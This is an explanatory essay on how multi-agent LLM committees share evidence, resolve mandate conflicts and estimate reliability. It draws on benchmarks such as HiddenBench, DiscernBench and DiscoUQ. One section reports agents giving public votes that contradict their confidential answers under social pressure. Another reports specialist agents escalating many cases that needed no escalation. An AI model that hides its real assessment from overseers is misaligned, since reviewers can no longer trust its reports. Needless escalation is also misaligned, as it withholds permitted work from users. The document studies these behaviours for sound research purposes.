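Evidence can be accurate and consistent but still incomplete. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which all members of a group share facts that favour a wrong answer, while the facts that point to the right answer are divided among them. No member knows which of their facts the others lack. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

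In one task, four agents decide whether to evacuate across a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. All four know that West City has well-supplied hotels and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold a similar pair of facts, about a supply truck and a fire, that rules out the tunnel. The correct choice is North Hill, which still has a driveway. If the agents discuss only the shared facts and agree on West City, they are wrong even though they have made no false claims and cited no conflicting sources.

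On three tasks of this kind, Li and colleagues compared agents built on GPT-4.1 with groups of people:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 agents | 1% | 23% | 73% |
| People | 13% | 39% | 60% |

Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time when the facts were split among their members, while single agents given all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The gap grew with group size. These rates do not measure how often ordinary committees miss a decisive fact, because the researchers included most of the tasks only after checking that GPT-4.1 usually failed with partial information and usually succeeded with all of it.

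A committee may also fail to use a fact after a member discloses it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) treats disclosing evidence and using it as separate bottlenecks. Its decision model gave more weight to facts labelled as held by more members. That weighting is reasonable if several agents verified a fact separately, but not if they all received it in the same briefing.

### Steering the discussion towards missing evidence

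Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a controller for these tasks. After every message, each agent reports a probability for each option, and the controller calculates six signals:

- group uncertainty, the entropy of the agents' average probabilities;
- disagreement, the average divergence of each agent from that average;
- redundancy, how far the latest message repeats earlier ones;
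- evidence gain, how far it adds a new fact that bears on the decision;
- communication cost, the length of the discussion so far;
- premature consensus, which is the leading option's probability times (1 − evidence gain).

The last signal is zero unless the discussion is still early, the leading option has a probability above 0.70 and the evidence gain is below 0.30. If the leading option reaches a probability of 0.85 early in the discussion, after a message with an evidence gain of 0.10, the signal is 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.77. If the message's evidence gain is 0.60 instead, the signal is zero.

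The simplest version of the controller follows fixed rules. If the group is confident but recent evidence is weak, it asks for a challenge to the leading option. If disagreement is high, it asks for an explanation. If messages are repetitive or uninformative, it asks for a fact that nobody has shared. Otherwise, it asks a quiet agent to contribute. It sends requests for challenges and explanations to the agent furthest from the group's average, and requests for evidence to the agent that has spoken least. Babu and colleagues also tried a small neural network and a language model as the controller.

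The table gives accuracy on HiddenBench for the rule-based version, with a selection of the models.

| Model | Agents speak in turn | Every agent has all the facts, no discussion | Consilience with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.5% | 35.9% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 63.1% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 82.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.1% | 95.4% | 100% |
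| Average of 15 models | 28.5% | 73.1% | 84.3% |

The other controllers averaged between 78.5% and 81.6%. On a second benchmark of generated travel-planning tasks, the fixed rules reached 65.4%, compared with 49.8% for agents speaking in turn and 36.6% for agents that had all the facts.

Agents with partial information beat agents with all of it, but the fully informed agents voted without any discussion, so Consilience also had more computation. Its prompts may explain part of the gain too, because they instruct every speaker to share relevant evidence and say whether it rules out an option. The results of removing the controller's actions one at a time fit this explanation. Average accuracy fell by 4.6 points without requests addressed to quiet agents, by 3.8 without requests for new facts and by 1.2 without challenges. Removing requests to explain disagreement did not lower accuracy.

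The signals about evidence also helped more than the signals about belief. With Qwen3-8B, a neural controller that used only redundancy, evidence gain and premature consensus succeeded on 37 of 45 tasks (82.2%), the same as with all six signals. With only uncertainty and disagreement, it succeeded on 34 (75.6%). The difference is only three tasks, so this is weak evidence.

Another version screens each proposed action with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee applies to Consilience's own score for the state of the discussion, not to whether the final answer is correct. With fixed rules, the 12 models tested both ways averaged 83% accuracy with screening and 82% without it.

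Like ECMR, Consilience uses its signals to steer a discussion. Better final answers don't establish that the same signals discriminate well between correct and incorrect answers after the discussion ends.

### Errors in scoring the evidence

Most of these measurements use a language model as the judge. In ECMR, the judge's labels for false consensus, valid support and role behaviour agreed with human labels at rates of 0.81 to 0.86. Human reviewers agreed with one another at rates of 0.79 to 0.83, so some of the judge's errors are in cases where the correct label is unclear.

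That is still a lot of error for measuring an uncommon problem. If the judge mislabels 15% of cases in each direction, regardless of the method that produced them, an actual false-consensus rate of *x* would appear as 0.15 + 0.7*x*. ECMR's reported 17% would then correspond to an actual rate of only about 3%, and the 40.7% for direct answers to about 37%, so the real improvement would be larger than reported. It would be smaller if the judge were more lenient towards long discussions that cite a lot of evidence.

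A judge can also credit a report for noticing a discrepancy other than the planted one. Zhang and colleagues found three such errors when they inspected some of the labels from their judge, Claude Sonnet 5. This problem does not affect their finding about the workers' summaries, because they used a text-matching program, not the judge, to track which figures reached each stage.

A more basic weakness of Consilience is that the model scoring evidence gain receives the options, the earlier discussion and the new message, but not the facts given to the speaker. If an agent invents a relevant fact, the scorer cannot check it and may record a large gain in evidence. The scorer is usually also the same model as the agents, so it may find the same false claims plausible.

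An operator can reduce reliance on judges by having each agent submit the identifier and version of every document it used and the passage it relied on. A program can then count how many distinct documents the four approvals are based on and check that the quoted passages exist. It could still miss that two documents draw on the same test run, so the records would also need to include where each document's data came from. Checking completeness is harder to automate. HiddenBench can measure completeness because the researchers know which facts they distributed, but the release committee would need a list, written in advance, of what any approval must establish, such as which version the tests covered.

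## Disagreement that comes from different mandates

The security agent on the release committee rejected the release with a stated confidence of 0.90. This implies a 0.10 probability that the release is sound only if the agent was judging whether it is sound. The agent may instead have been 90% sure that its mandate forbids the release. If asked directly for the probability of a failure, it might answer 0.15, close to the estimates of the four agents that approved. The average probability that the release is sound would then be 0.83 instead of 0.68, and the split would come from the agents' different mandates rather than different views of the facts.

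### Why "correct" needs a ruling

Mandates can affect votes through the risk each agent tolerates. If a good release gains 1, a failed one loses *L* and deferring costs nothing, then under the act-or-defer rule an agent should approve when the chance of failure, *f*, satisfies

*f* < 1 / (1 + *L*)

The right-hand side is the agent's tolerance. If a failure loses 4 under the cost agent's mandate and 19 under the security agent's, their tolerances are 0.20 and 0.05. When both put the chance of failure at 0.11, the cost agent should approve and the security agent should reject, and neither has made a mistake.

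Observing the outcome doesn't resolve the disagreement. Out of 100 such releases, about 89 will work and 11 will fail. Shipping all of them produces a net gain of 89 − 44 = 45 by the cost agent's values and a net loss of 209 − 89 = 120 by the security agent's.

So *r*, the probability that the decision is correct, is undefined until someone with authority rules which mandate prevails, or how much of one to trade for another. The release example contains two such rulings. The thirty-day test for a correct approval ignores cost, so a release that doubled the hosting bill could still count as correct. Setting *L* = 9 fixes the committee's tolerance at 0.10, so a release with an 11% chance of failure narrowly misses the threshold, however many agents would have shipped it.

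### When majorities on the facts and the verdict conflict

Even when all the agents apply the same rule, the committee's decision can be unclear. Suppose the rule is to ship only if the tests covered the current version and the rollback plan works.

| Agent | Tests covered the current version | Rollback plan works | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
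| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three agents accept each premise, and the rule is to ship when both premises hold, yet two of the three vote against shipping. The majority judgments are therefore inconsistent, even though each agent's own judgments are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) generalized it by proving that no procedure that treats all agents alike and all propositions alike can always turn consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent set of collective ones.

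The designer must therefore choose in advance whether to count votes on the premises or on the verdict, and neither is always more reliable. Suppose that each premise is as likely to be true as false, and that each agent judges each premise independently with accuracy 0.8. A 2–1 vote for a premise is then right with probability 0.8, so both premises hold with probability 0.64, and shipping is probably right despite the vote against it. At an accuracy of 0.7, the probability that both hold is 0.49, so the vote against shipping is very slightly more likely to be right than wrong. At a threshold of 0.90, the committee should defer in both cases.

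Mandates make this pattern more likely if each agent is strict about its own duty and lenient about the others'. If three agents are each responsible for one premise and reject only that one, all three premises pass 2–1, but the vote against shipping is unanimous. Specialists may also deserve more weight on their own premises. If each agent is right 90% of the time about its own premise and 60% about the others, a premise that its specialist rejects and the other two accept has only a 20% chance of being true.

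### The pooling test

A simple illustrative test can separate factual disagreement from mandate tension. Each agent estimates the probability of the same event, such as a failure within thirty days. The operator combines the estimates into one, applies each agent's tolerance to it, and checks whether the dissent remains.

| Case | Failure estimates | Tolerances | Votes | Median estimate | Votes after pooling |
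|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | ship, ship, reject | 0.11 | ship, ship, reject |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.30, 0.04 | 0.10 for all | ship, reject, ship | 0.04 | ship, ship, ship |
| 3 | 0.16, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | ship, ship, ship | 0.12 | ship, ship, reject |

The dissent remains in case 1, because the agents nearly agree about the risk but differ in how much of it they accept, and it disappears in case 2. In case 3 the vote is unanimous despite mandate tension, because the third agent's risk estimate was much lower than the others' and it would not have approved otherwise. A committee that looks for tension only after a split vote would miss this case.

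Pooling the estimates in case 2 would remove the dissent without answering it. All the agents share one tolerance, so any pooled estimate would make their votes unanimous, but the verdict depends on the pooling method. They would all vote to ship if given the median (0.04) and to reject if given the mean (0.127). The agent that estimated 0.30 may also be the only one that found a serious flaw, in which case the median discards the most important fact in the case. The operator should ask for that agent's evidence, show it to the others and collect new estimates before pooling.

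The test also needs tolerances. It is safest for the operator to write them into each mandate, because an agent that can choose its tolerance after seeing the case can justify any vote.

### Similar reasons, different conclusions

Many committees give reasons instead of numerical estimates. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose looking for mandate tension in those reasons. If agents describe a case in similar terms but reach different decisions, they probably weigh the same considerations differently. If their descriptions differ too, they may have understood the case differently. The entropy split between individual uncertainty and disagreement can't distinguish these two cases, because it uses only the agents' probabilities.

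The method converts each agent's written justification into an embedding and averages the similarity over all pairs of agents. Combining that average with the vote gives four states, each with a default action:

| | Agents mostly agree | Agents disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons | Decide automatically | Escalate to a human |
| Different reasons | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations | Seek more context or hold another round |

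Other rules can override these defaults. A legal requirement can force escalation of a case that all the agents agree on, and a low-risk case may not be worth a reviewer's time even if the agents' values conflict.

The proposal's weakness is that embeddings capture topic more readily than truth. "The load test passed" and "the load test failed" share almost all their words, so two agents that contradict each other on a fact could appear to reason alike. The pooling test would detect this because the agents' failure estimates would differ.

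### The content-moderation test

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested the idea on comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which keeps each human annotator's rating instead of one official label. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano decided whether to keep or remove each comment. Each copy had a prompt that emphasized one concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. The researchers set the similarity threshold on 200 comments and tested it on 1,000 others.

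| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Mostly agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Mostly agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 |

Human annotators disagreed most about the comments that the proposal marks as value conflicts. In one of these, the writer complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what others had built. All the agents noticed the reference to a group, the degrading language and the political context, but the harm and community-norms agents voted to remove the comment, while the free-expression and legal agents voted to keep it. Wawer and Chudziak caution that missing context, such as who the people were, could also explain the split.

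They then used the four states to pick out the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement.

| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four states | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Trained classifier (200 labelled comments) | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Dissimilarity of reasons alone | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Vote entropy | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.47 |

F1 combines precision (the share of flagged comments that belong in the target group) with recall (the share of the target group that was flagged). Flagging all 762 comments on which the agents disagreed could have scored at most about 0.49, since only about 250 were in the target group. The similarity of the agents' reasons therefore seems to provide information that their votes don't. The advantage over dissimilarity alone was about the same with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3. It disappeared when all five agents had identical prompts,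 which suggests that the signal comes from the assigned perspectives and not just from sampling a model five times.

In the table of states, comments with similar reasons have an average human disagreement of about 0.76, and those with different reasons about 0.64. This is hard to reconcile with the positive correlation of 0.38 that the paper reports between dissimilarity of reasons and human disagreement. The results could both be true if disagreement rises with dissimilarity within the large group of comments with different reasons, but the averages provide no evidence of that.

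An earlier check on 600 comments gives less support to the distinction between the two kinds of disagreement. Human disagreement averaged 0.78 when the agents disagreed for similar reasons and 0.75 when they disagreed for different reasons. The four-state rule had an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for dissimilarity alone, but its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 420 comments. Only 76 were disagreements with similar reasons, so the F1 of 0.55 does not measure how well escalating only those comments would work.

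The definition of agreement is a bigger obstacle for the release committee. The method counts four votes out of five as agreement, so with two options, only a 3–2 vote counts as disagreement. A security agent that objects alone would therefore never trigger an escalation for value conflict. The method also predicts whether people will disagree about a comment, which is different from reliability, since people may disagree because the comment is unclear or the annotators were careless. Nobody tested whether escalating these comments led to better moderation.

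### Whether graders can tell the types apart

An operator could instead ask a language model to read the discussion and classify each disagreement, but the type of disagreement is not always obvious from what the agents say. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents solve mazes in which each agent could see only about half of the cells and both had to agree on each move.

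In a conversation between two Grok-3 agents, one gave coordinates as row then column and the other read them as column then row. A grader could mistake this for a dispute about where the walls were. Similarly, committee members could give different failure estimates because one counts any rollback as a failure and another counts only security incidents.

People with a written codebook can identify some kinds of conflict fairly consistently. Two experts labelled 330 discussions among medical agents for *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025). Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.72 for unresolved conflicts and 0.88 for cases where an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. But neither category distinguishes conflicts over facts from conflicts over values.

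### Whether assigned roles change judgements

Disagreement between agents with different mandates can be informative only if their roles affect their judgements in the intended way. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated outpatient clinic, in a paper on whether teams of AI agents can weigh competing goals in healthcare. Three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, represented patient intake, the provider and the scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers used ten clinic descriptions and varied the conditions, for example by lengthening the waiting time.

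The roles had their intended effect before any discussion. Each agent gave more relative weight to its own concern than the other two did on average: intake to waiting, the provider to overtime and the scheduler to idle time. This was true of all three agents under all four conditions. The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging either scores alone or scores with arguments.

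| | Role difference kept | Unclear | Role difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After mechanical averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Mechanical averaging moved every score part of the way towards the group's mean without calling a model, so it necessarily kept the agents' scores in the same order. The discussions did not keep that order, even though the prompts restated each agent's role in every round.

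Discussion did not always bring agreement either. When the clinic faced heavy overtime, the spread of the agents' weights roughly doubled, from 0.022 to 0.045 after they exchanged scores and to 0.043 after they exchanged arguments. Their disagreement also no longer matched their duties, so an operator who measured tension then would mistake noise for a conflict of mandates. The agents responded less to the facts as well. When overtime increased, its importance score rose by 2.5 points before discussion but by only 1.0 to 1.3 points afterwards.

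In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues tried to infer the agents' trade-offs from their choices. Agents representing patients, physicians and operations staff chose between pairs of emergency-department plans, each with a waiting time and a number of opening hours. The choices depended largely on which plan appeared first. Taking the plans' outcomes into account improved predictions of the choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. This is another reason to write tolerances into the mandates instead of inferring them from an agent's behaviour, although larger models may be more consistent than the small local ones in this study.

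### When a final agent settles the conflict

Some designs leave the final decision to an additional agent. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested this on 600 scenarios derived from public records such as aviation accident reports. Each scenario had four versions of a request that differed in pressure, and an agent had to comply, refuse or escalate. Three specialists looked for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight. If they disagreed, they saw one another's answers and could revise their own. A final agent then decided.

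The table gives the results for all eight models. The last column is calculated from the paper's overall accuracy and its accuracy on conflicts.

| Model | Cases with conflict | Right on conflicts | Gain over majority vote (points) | Right without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 56% | 12.3 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 38% | 4.6 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84% | 42% | 3.1 | 80% |
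| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 66% | 46% | 2.5 | 80% |
| Phi-4 14B | 59% | 44% | 9.3 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 42% | 17.3 | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59% | 49% | 1.0 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27% | 70% | 42.3 | 47% |

Choosing at random among three actions would be right about a third of the time, so most of the final agents resolved conflicts poorly. Seven of the eight models were less accurate when their specialists disagreed. The exception, Llama 3.2 3B, was more accurate, so an operator should check the particular committee before assuming that disagreement lowers reliability.

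What counts as right here also depends on a ruling about when to refuse and when to escalate. The benchmark's labels apply one such standard, and Sheshanarayana and Magar acknowledge that institutions draw this boundary differently.

Part of the problem was that a lone specialist's influence depended on the model and the recommendation. When only one specialist recommended escalation, Mistral's final agent followed it 69.8% of the time, but it followed a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B followed lone refusals 89.6% of the time, and Llama 3.2 3B followed lone recommendations to comply 80.5% of the time. Nobody had told these agents to give one mandate priority over another, so the choice of model in effect determined the ruling.

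The specialists also caused many needless escalations. A single agent escalated 3.8% of the cases that called for compliance or refusal. One specialist that considered all three concerns, followed by a final agent, raised this to 15.8%, and three separate specialists raised it to 28.3%. Average accuracy was 59.1% with the single agent, 59.9% with one specialist and 55.5% with three. With Phi-4, removing the oversight specialist cut needless escalation from 41.9% to 22.7% and raised accuracy from 59.9% to 66.6%. All three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, so a committee that included a specialist arguing for action might behave differently. The models are also old or small, and each ran only once in each design.

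### Public votes and private positions

An agent's public vote may also reflect its relationship with the other agents. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents discuss a promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave one answer that its partner would see and another that it was told would stay confidential. Both answers came from the same model with the same role and conversation history. The study covered ten models and 750 runs.

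With no added social pressure, the targeted agent took different sides in its public and confidential answers 2.8% of the time. When the prompt gave that agent a reason to side with its partner, such as a past favour or a future funding decision, the rate rose to 39.9%. When the added context supported the agent's own role, the rate was 0.5%. In one promotion case, the agent publicly supported the candidate, partly to "honor my sponsor's influence", but said confidentially that the evidence was insufficient.

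Under pressure from a past relationship, the two answers conflicted in 92% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 85% for Grok 4, 60% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. None of the prompts told the agents to agree.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the confidential answer as a second output for a different audience, which may not be what the model "really" concludes. They did not measure whether the public or the confidential answer was more accurate. Still, a committee that records only public votes could miss the disagreement it was designed to detect. For example, the security agent may approve a release that exceeds its tolerance if its prompt says that the product lead will review its work. Operators can leave such relationships out of the prompts and collect votes that no other agent will see. A difference between an agent's public and private votes is itself a reason to review the case.

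### A penalty or a separate reason to defer

There are two main ways to use mandate tension when deciding whether to act or defer. One is to lower the reliability estimate when tension is high, either by a fixed amount or through a tension term in a fitted model. The other is to leave the estimate unchanged and defer whenever the dissent remains after pooling, however high the estimate is.

A penalty is simple, since the committee still compares one number with one threshold. The DiscernBench results give it some support, because for most models a conflict between specialists predicted mistakes. But the size of the penalty has to be set from past cases with known correct answers, which exist only if somebody has already decided between the mandates. Without that decision, the penalty is an arbitrary deduction that lets the committee ignore one of them. With a penalty of 0.05, for example,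 a release with *r* = 0.97 would still clear a threshold of 0.90 without anyone considering whether the security mandate should have stopped it.

A penalty also hides why a case was deferred. An estimate of 0.85 might mean that the evidence is weak, or that the evidence is strong and the mandates conflict. In the first case, an engineer can run more tests. In the second case, someone with authority over both security and cost has to decide, and their value comes from that authority rather than from being right more often than the committee. The rule that compares *r* with the reviewer's accuracy *h* doesn't apply in the second case, because neither is defined before the ruling. Wawer and Chudziak's default actions reflect the same distinction by sending value conflicts to a human and misunderstandings back for more context.

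A separate rule increases the number of deferrals. If each of three mandates opposed the committee's decision in 10% of cases, independently of the others, the committee would defer 27% of the time on these grounds alone. An agent with a very low tolerance for failure could block nearly everything. If the security agent tolerates a 5% chance of failure and few releases are that safe, it will still dissent after pooling almost every time, and its dissent will give little information about any particular release.

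While the conflict between mandates is unresolved, a separate reason to defer is the better design, provided that each deferral produces a ruling the committee can reuse. After seeing case 1, the product owner might set the committee's tolerance at 0.10, or decide that the security agent's limit of 0.05 applies only to releases that handle customer data. Later cases of the same kind then have a defined correct answer, and the committee needs to defer only when it is unsure of the facts or the ruling doesn't cover the case. A penalty can then be justified too, if splits between mandates still predict errors in the committee's record.

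Some conflicts don't need a ruling because every reasonable ruling would lead to the same decision. If the pooled chance of failure is 0.02, tolerances of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 all permit the release. Boresta and colleagues made a similar comparison in their clinic. They chose one schedule using the average weights and another to protect against the worst case within the observed range of weights. The two schedules differed in ten of 16 comparisons. In one, the schedule based on average weights had 27 more minutes of patient waiting but ten fewer minutes each of idle time and overtime. The range of weights included random variation as well as differences between roles, so not all ten differences were conflicts that a manager needed to settle.

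## Combining the signals into one estimate

The release committee has a vote margin of 0.6, a confidence spread of 0.29 and one rejection that may come from the security mandate. Suppose its evidence also scores 0.5 for consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1. The act-or-defer rule uses a single *r*, so the operator has to combine these signals into one number. The table lists the four main ways to do this. A labelled case is a past decision that somebody has checked against the outcome.

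| Method | How it works | Data it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-weighted sum | Adds the signals, using weights the designer chose | None for the score, but labelled cases to turn it into a probability | The weights are guesses, and one strong signal can hide a bad one |
| Blocking rule | Acts only if every signal is within its limit | Some labelled cases to set the limits | Defers many sound decisions and gives no probability |
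| Logistic model | Fits the weights to past outcomes | Labelled cases that include enough mistakes | The weights are unstable in small samples and go wrong when the base rate changes |
| Flexible learned model | Also learns curves and interactions between signals | Many more labelled cases | It learns accidents of the sample, and its errors are hard to trace |

### Hand-set weights and blocking rules

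A hand-weighted sum might be 0.4 × margin + 0.3 × (1 − spread) + 0.3 × evidence consistency, which gives the release 0.60. Nobody has compared this score with outcomes, so it can't be read as a probability, even though it looks like one. The equal weights on spread and evidence consistency can also mislead, because the spread is a standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 and can't exceed 0.5. It can therefore change the score by at most 0.15, half as much as evidence consistency can.

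Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, grade answers with three judge models whose votes are weighted 6, 3 and 2. With those weights alone, the first judge outvotes the other two together. For one measure, whether a source supports a claim, they also require two judges to agree, which gives the other two some influence.

Guessed weights can still help. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1-nano and gave "very confident" answers a weight of 3, "moderately confident" ones 2 and "uncertain" ones 1. Voting with these weights beat plain voting across eight classification tasks. The paper treats the result as evidence that the labels rank answers usefully, not that they are calibrated, and advises testing such weights on the target task before deployment.

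A blocking rule might require a margin of at least 0.5, a spread of at most 0.25 and an evidence score of at least 0.75. The release fails the last two tests, so the committee defers. *BoardroomAI* (2026), a design for committees that a person can steer, has a similar rule that also covers mandates. Its moderator asks a human to decide when, among other things, a sensitive decision is nearly tied, sources conflict or the choice involves a trade-off between values. But each extra test also blocks some sound decisions. If four tests each independently block 10% of them, the committee acts on only 66% of its sound decisions.

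Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a softer version called SCUR, for panels of judge models that choose between two answers. It combines three warnings:

- *U*: the panel's estimated preference is close to even.
- *C*: the judges' own probabilities are uncertain, or differ from what the other judges' responses predict.
- *S*: the preference is likely to change if the answers swap places or the grading instructions change.

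SCUR converts each warning into a percentile *z* among reference cases, which puts them on the same scale without any labels. The risk score is then

1 − [(1 − *z*ᵤ)(1 − *z*꜀)(1 − *z*ₛ)]^(1/3)

In one case, 17 judges unanimously chose the answer that people had not preferred. The percentiles were 0.65, 0.48 and almost 1.00. Their plain average is 0.71, but the SCUR score is 0.97, because the third percentile makes one factor close to zero, which pulls the whole product down. Another case, from a different benchmark, had percentiles of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, for which the average and the SCUR score are both 0.79. SCUR therefore ranks the first case as riskier, which reverses the ranking by plain average.

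Across five benchmarks, SCUR separated wrong panel decisions from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the entropy of the panel's average probability and 0.63 for vote entropy. On cases where the judges voted unanimously, SCUR's AUROC was 0.69, while vote entropy can only score 0.5.

A SCUR score of 0.79 does not mean a 79% chance of error. Ba and colleagues cut the error rate on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 23% to 6% by accepting only the lower-risk half of the questions, but an operator would need labelled cases to measure those rates. SCUR also measures risk against the panel's shared preference, so it can miss a mistake that all the judges make confidently and under every condition.

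### A logistic model for the release

A logistic model adds weighted signals too, but it adds them on the log-odds scale and takes the weights from past outcomes. The coefficients below are invented for illustration:

logit *r* = −0.5 + 3(margin) − 4(spread) + 2(evidence consistency)

where logit *r* is the logarithm of *r* / (1 − *r*). For the release this gives −0.5 + 1.8 − 1.16 + 1.0 = 1.14, so *r* is about 0.76. If the agents' citations turn out to be fully consistent, the evidence score rises to 1.0 and adds another 1 to the total. The odds are then 2.7 times higher and *r* is about 0.89, still just below the threshold of 0.90.

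The release stays below the threshold because the security agent objected with high confidence. If it had rejected the release with a confidence of 0.55 instead of 0.90, the vote would still be four to one, but the spread would be 0.16 and *r* would be about 0.93 with fully consistent evidence.

The same formula would allow a release that the blocking rule would stop. A unanimous committee with no spread and an evidence score of zero gets −0.5 + 3 = 2.5, or *r* = 0.92. Strong agreement makes up for missing evidence, which is risky if the agents agree because they all copied one report. An operator can add a term for strong agreement with little evidence, or require a minimum evidence score before using the formula.

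The formula also ignores the average confidence. Five approvals at 0.55 get the same *r* as five at 0.95 because neither set has any spread. A real model should therefore include the average as well.

The intercept, −0.5 here, reflects how often decisions are right in the data used for fitting, and it can badly distort the estimate in a new setting. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) combined evidence from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with two standard fusion formulas. The calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.46 for Opus and from 0.21 to 0.46 for GPT-5.5. The paper attributes the increase to a prior of 89.8%, taken from the training data and applied to a sample in which the two classes were equally common. Such a prior multiplies the odds by 8.8, which turns a probability of 0.30 into 0.79. A simple average left the calibration error at 0.16 for Opus and lowered it to 0.13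 for GPT-5.5.

### Adding a mandate term

If, as before, the security agent rejects because of its mandate and puts the probability of a failure at 0.15, the spread falls from 0.29 to 0.05, and with fully consistent evidence *r* rises to 0.96. The operator could now add a term that subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds whenever dissent remains after pooling.

| Treatment of the security agent's rejection | *r* | Decision |
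|---|---|---|
| Read as a 0.10 probability that the release is sound | 0.89 | Defer |
| Replaced by its estimate of the failure risk | 0.96 | Ship |
| The same, with a mandate term of −0.5 | 0.93 | Ship |
| The same, with a mandate term of −1 | 0.89 | Defer |
| The same, with mandate tension as a separate reason to defer | 0.96 | Defer until someone rules |

The decision depends on whether the magnitude of the mandate term is above or below 0.9. We can determine this from past outcomes only if somebody has already ruled on similar conflicts, so until then it is safer to use the separate reason to defer.

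### DiscoUQ

*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) provides the most complete test of a fitted model. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B independently answered 2,750 questions. Each was prompted to reason in a different style, as an analytical reasoner, a devil's advocate, a knowledge specialist, an intuitive responder or a systematic verifier. The estimator had to predict whether the majority answer was correct.

When the agents disagreed, which happened on 59% of questions, the same model read all five explanations and scored six features:

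- evidence overlap, or how far the majority and minority cite the same facts;
- how much new information the minority adds;
- how sound the minority's argument is;
- how certain the majority's language sounds;
- how complex the reasoning is;
- whether the explanations diverge early, midway or only at the conclusion.

For a unanimous vote, the method fills in default values, such as full overlap and no minority argument.

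Jiang fitted two logistic models and a small neural network. The first logistic model uses these features and the vote share. The second uses the vote share and seven distances between embeddings of the explanations, such as the distance between the centres of the majority and minority groups. The neural network uses all of these inputs plus the agents' average stated confidence. Each model made its predictions on questions that were not used to fit it.

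The table compares them with plain vote share and with another call to the model, which reads all five responses and gives its own answer and confidence. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the calibration error.

| Estimator | StrategyQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.65 / 0.10 | 0.84 / 0.11 | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.09 | 0.77 / 0.08 |
| Model reads all responses | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.82 / 0.06 | 0.81 / 0.10 | 0.87 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.10 |
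| Logistic, reasoning features | 0.71 / 0.01 | 0.87 / 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.06 | 0.77 / 0.02 | 0.80 / 0.04 |
| Logistic, embeddings | 0.68 / 0.03 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.80 / 0.04 | 0.78 / 0.04 | 0.77 / 0.04 |
| Neural network | 0.69 / 0.04 | 0.87 / 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.07 | 0.73 / 0.01 | 0.79 / 0.04 |

The lower calibration error is weak evidence that the features help. The fitted models were trained on labelled answers, while vote share was used as a raw probability, and recalibrating vote share on labelled cases would have removed much of its error too. The gain of 0.03 in average AUROC is better evidence, because recalibration can't produce it. The features helped most where the vote was least informative. Among 243 TruthfulQA questions with a 4–1 vote, the first logistic model reached an AUROC of 0.90, whereas vote share gives all of those questions the same score.

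They should not help with unanimous votes, because the method gives every unanimous vote the same default values. This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.59 that Jiang reports for unanimous answers on StrategyQA.

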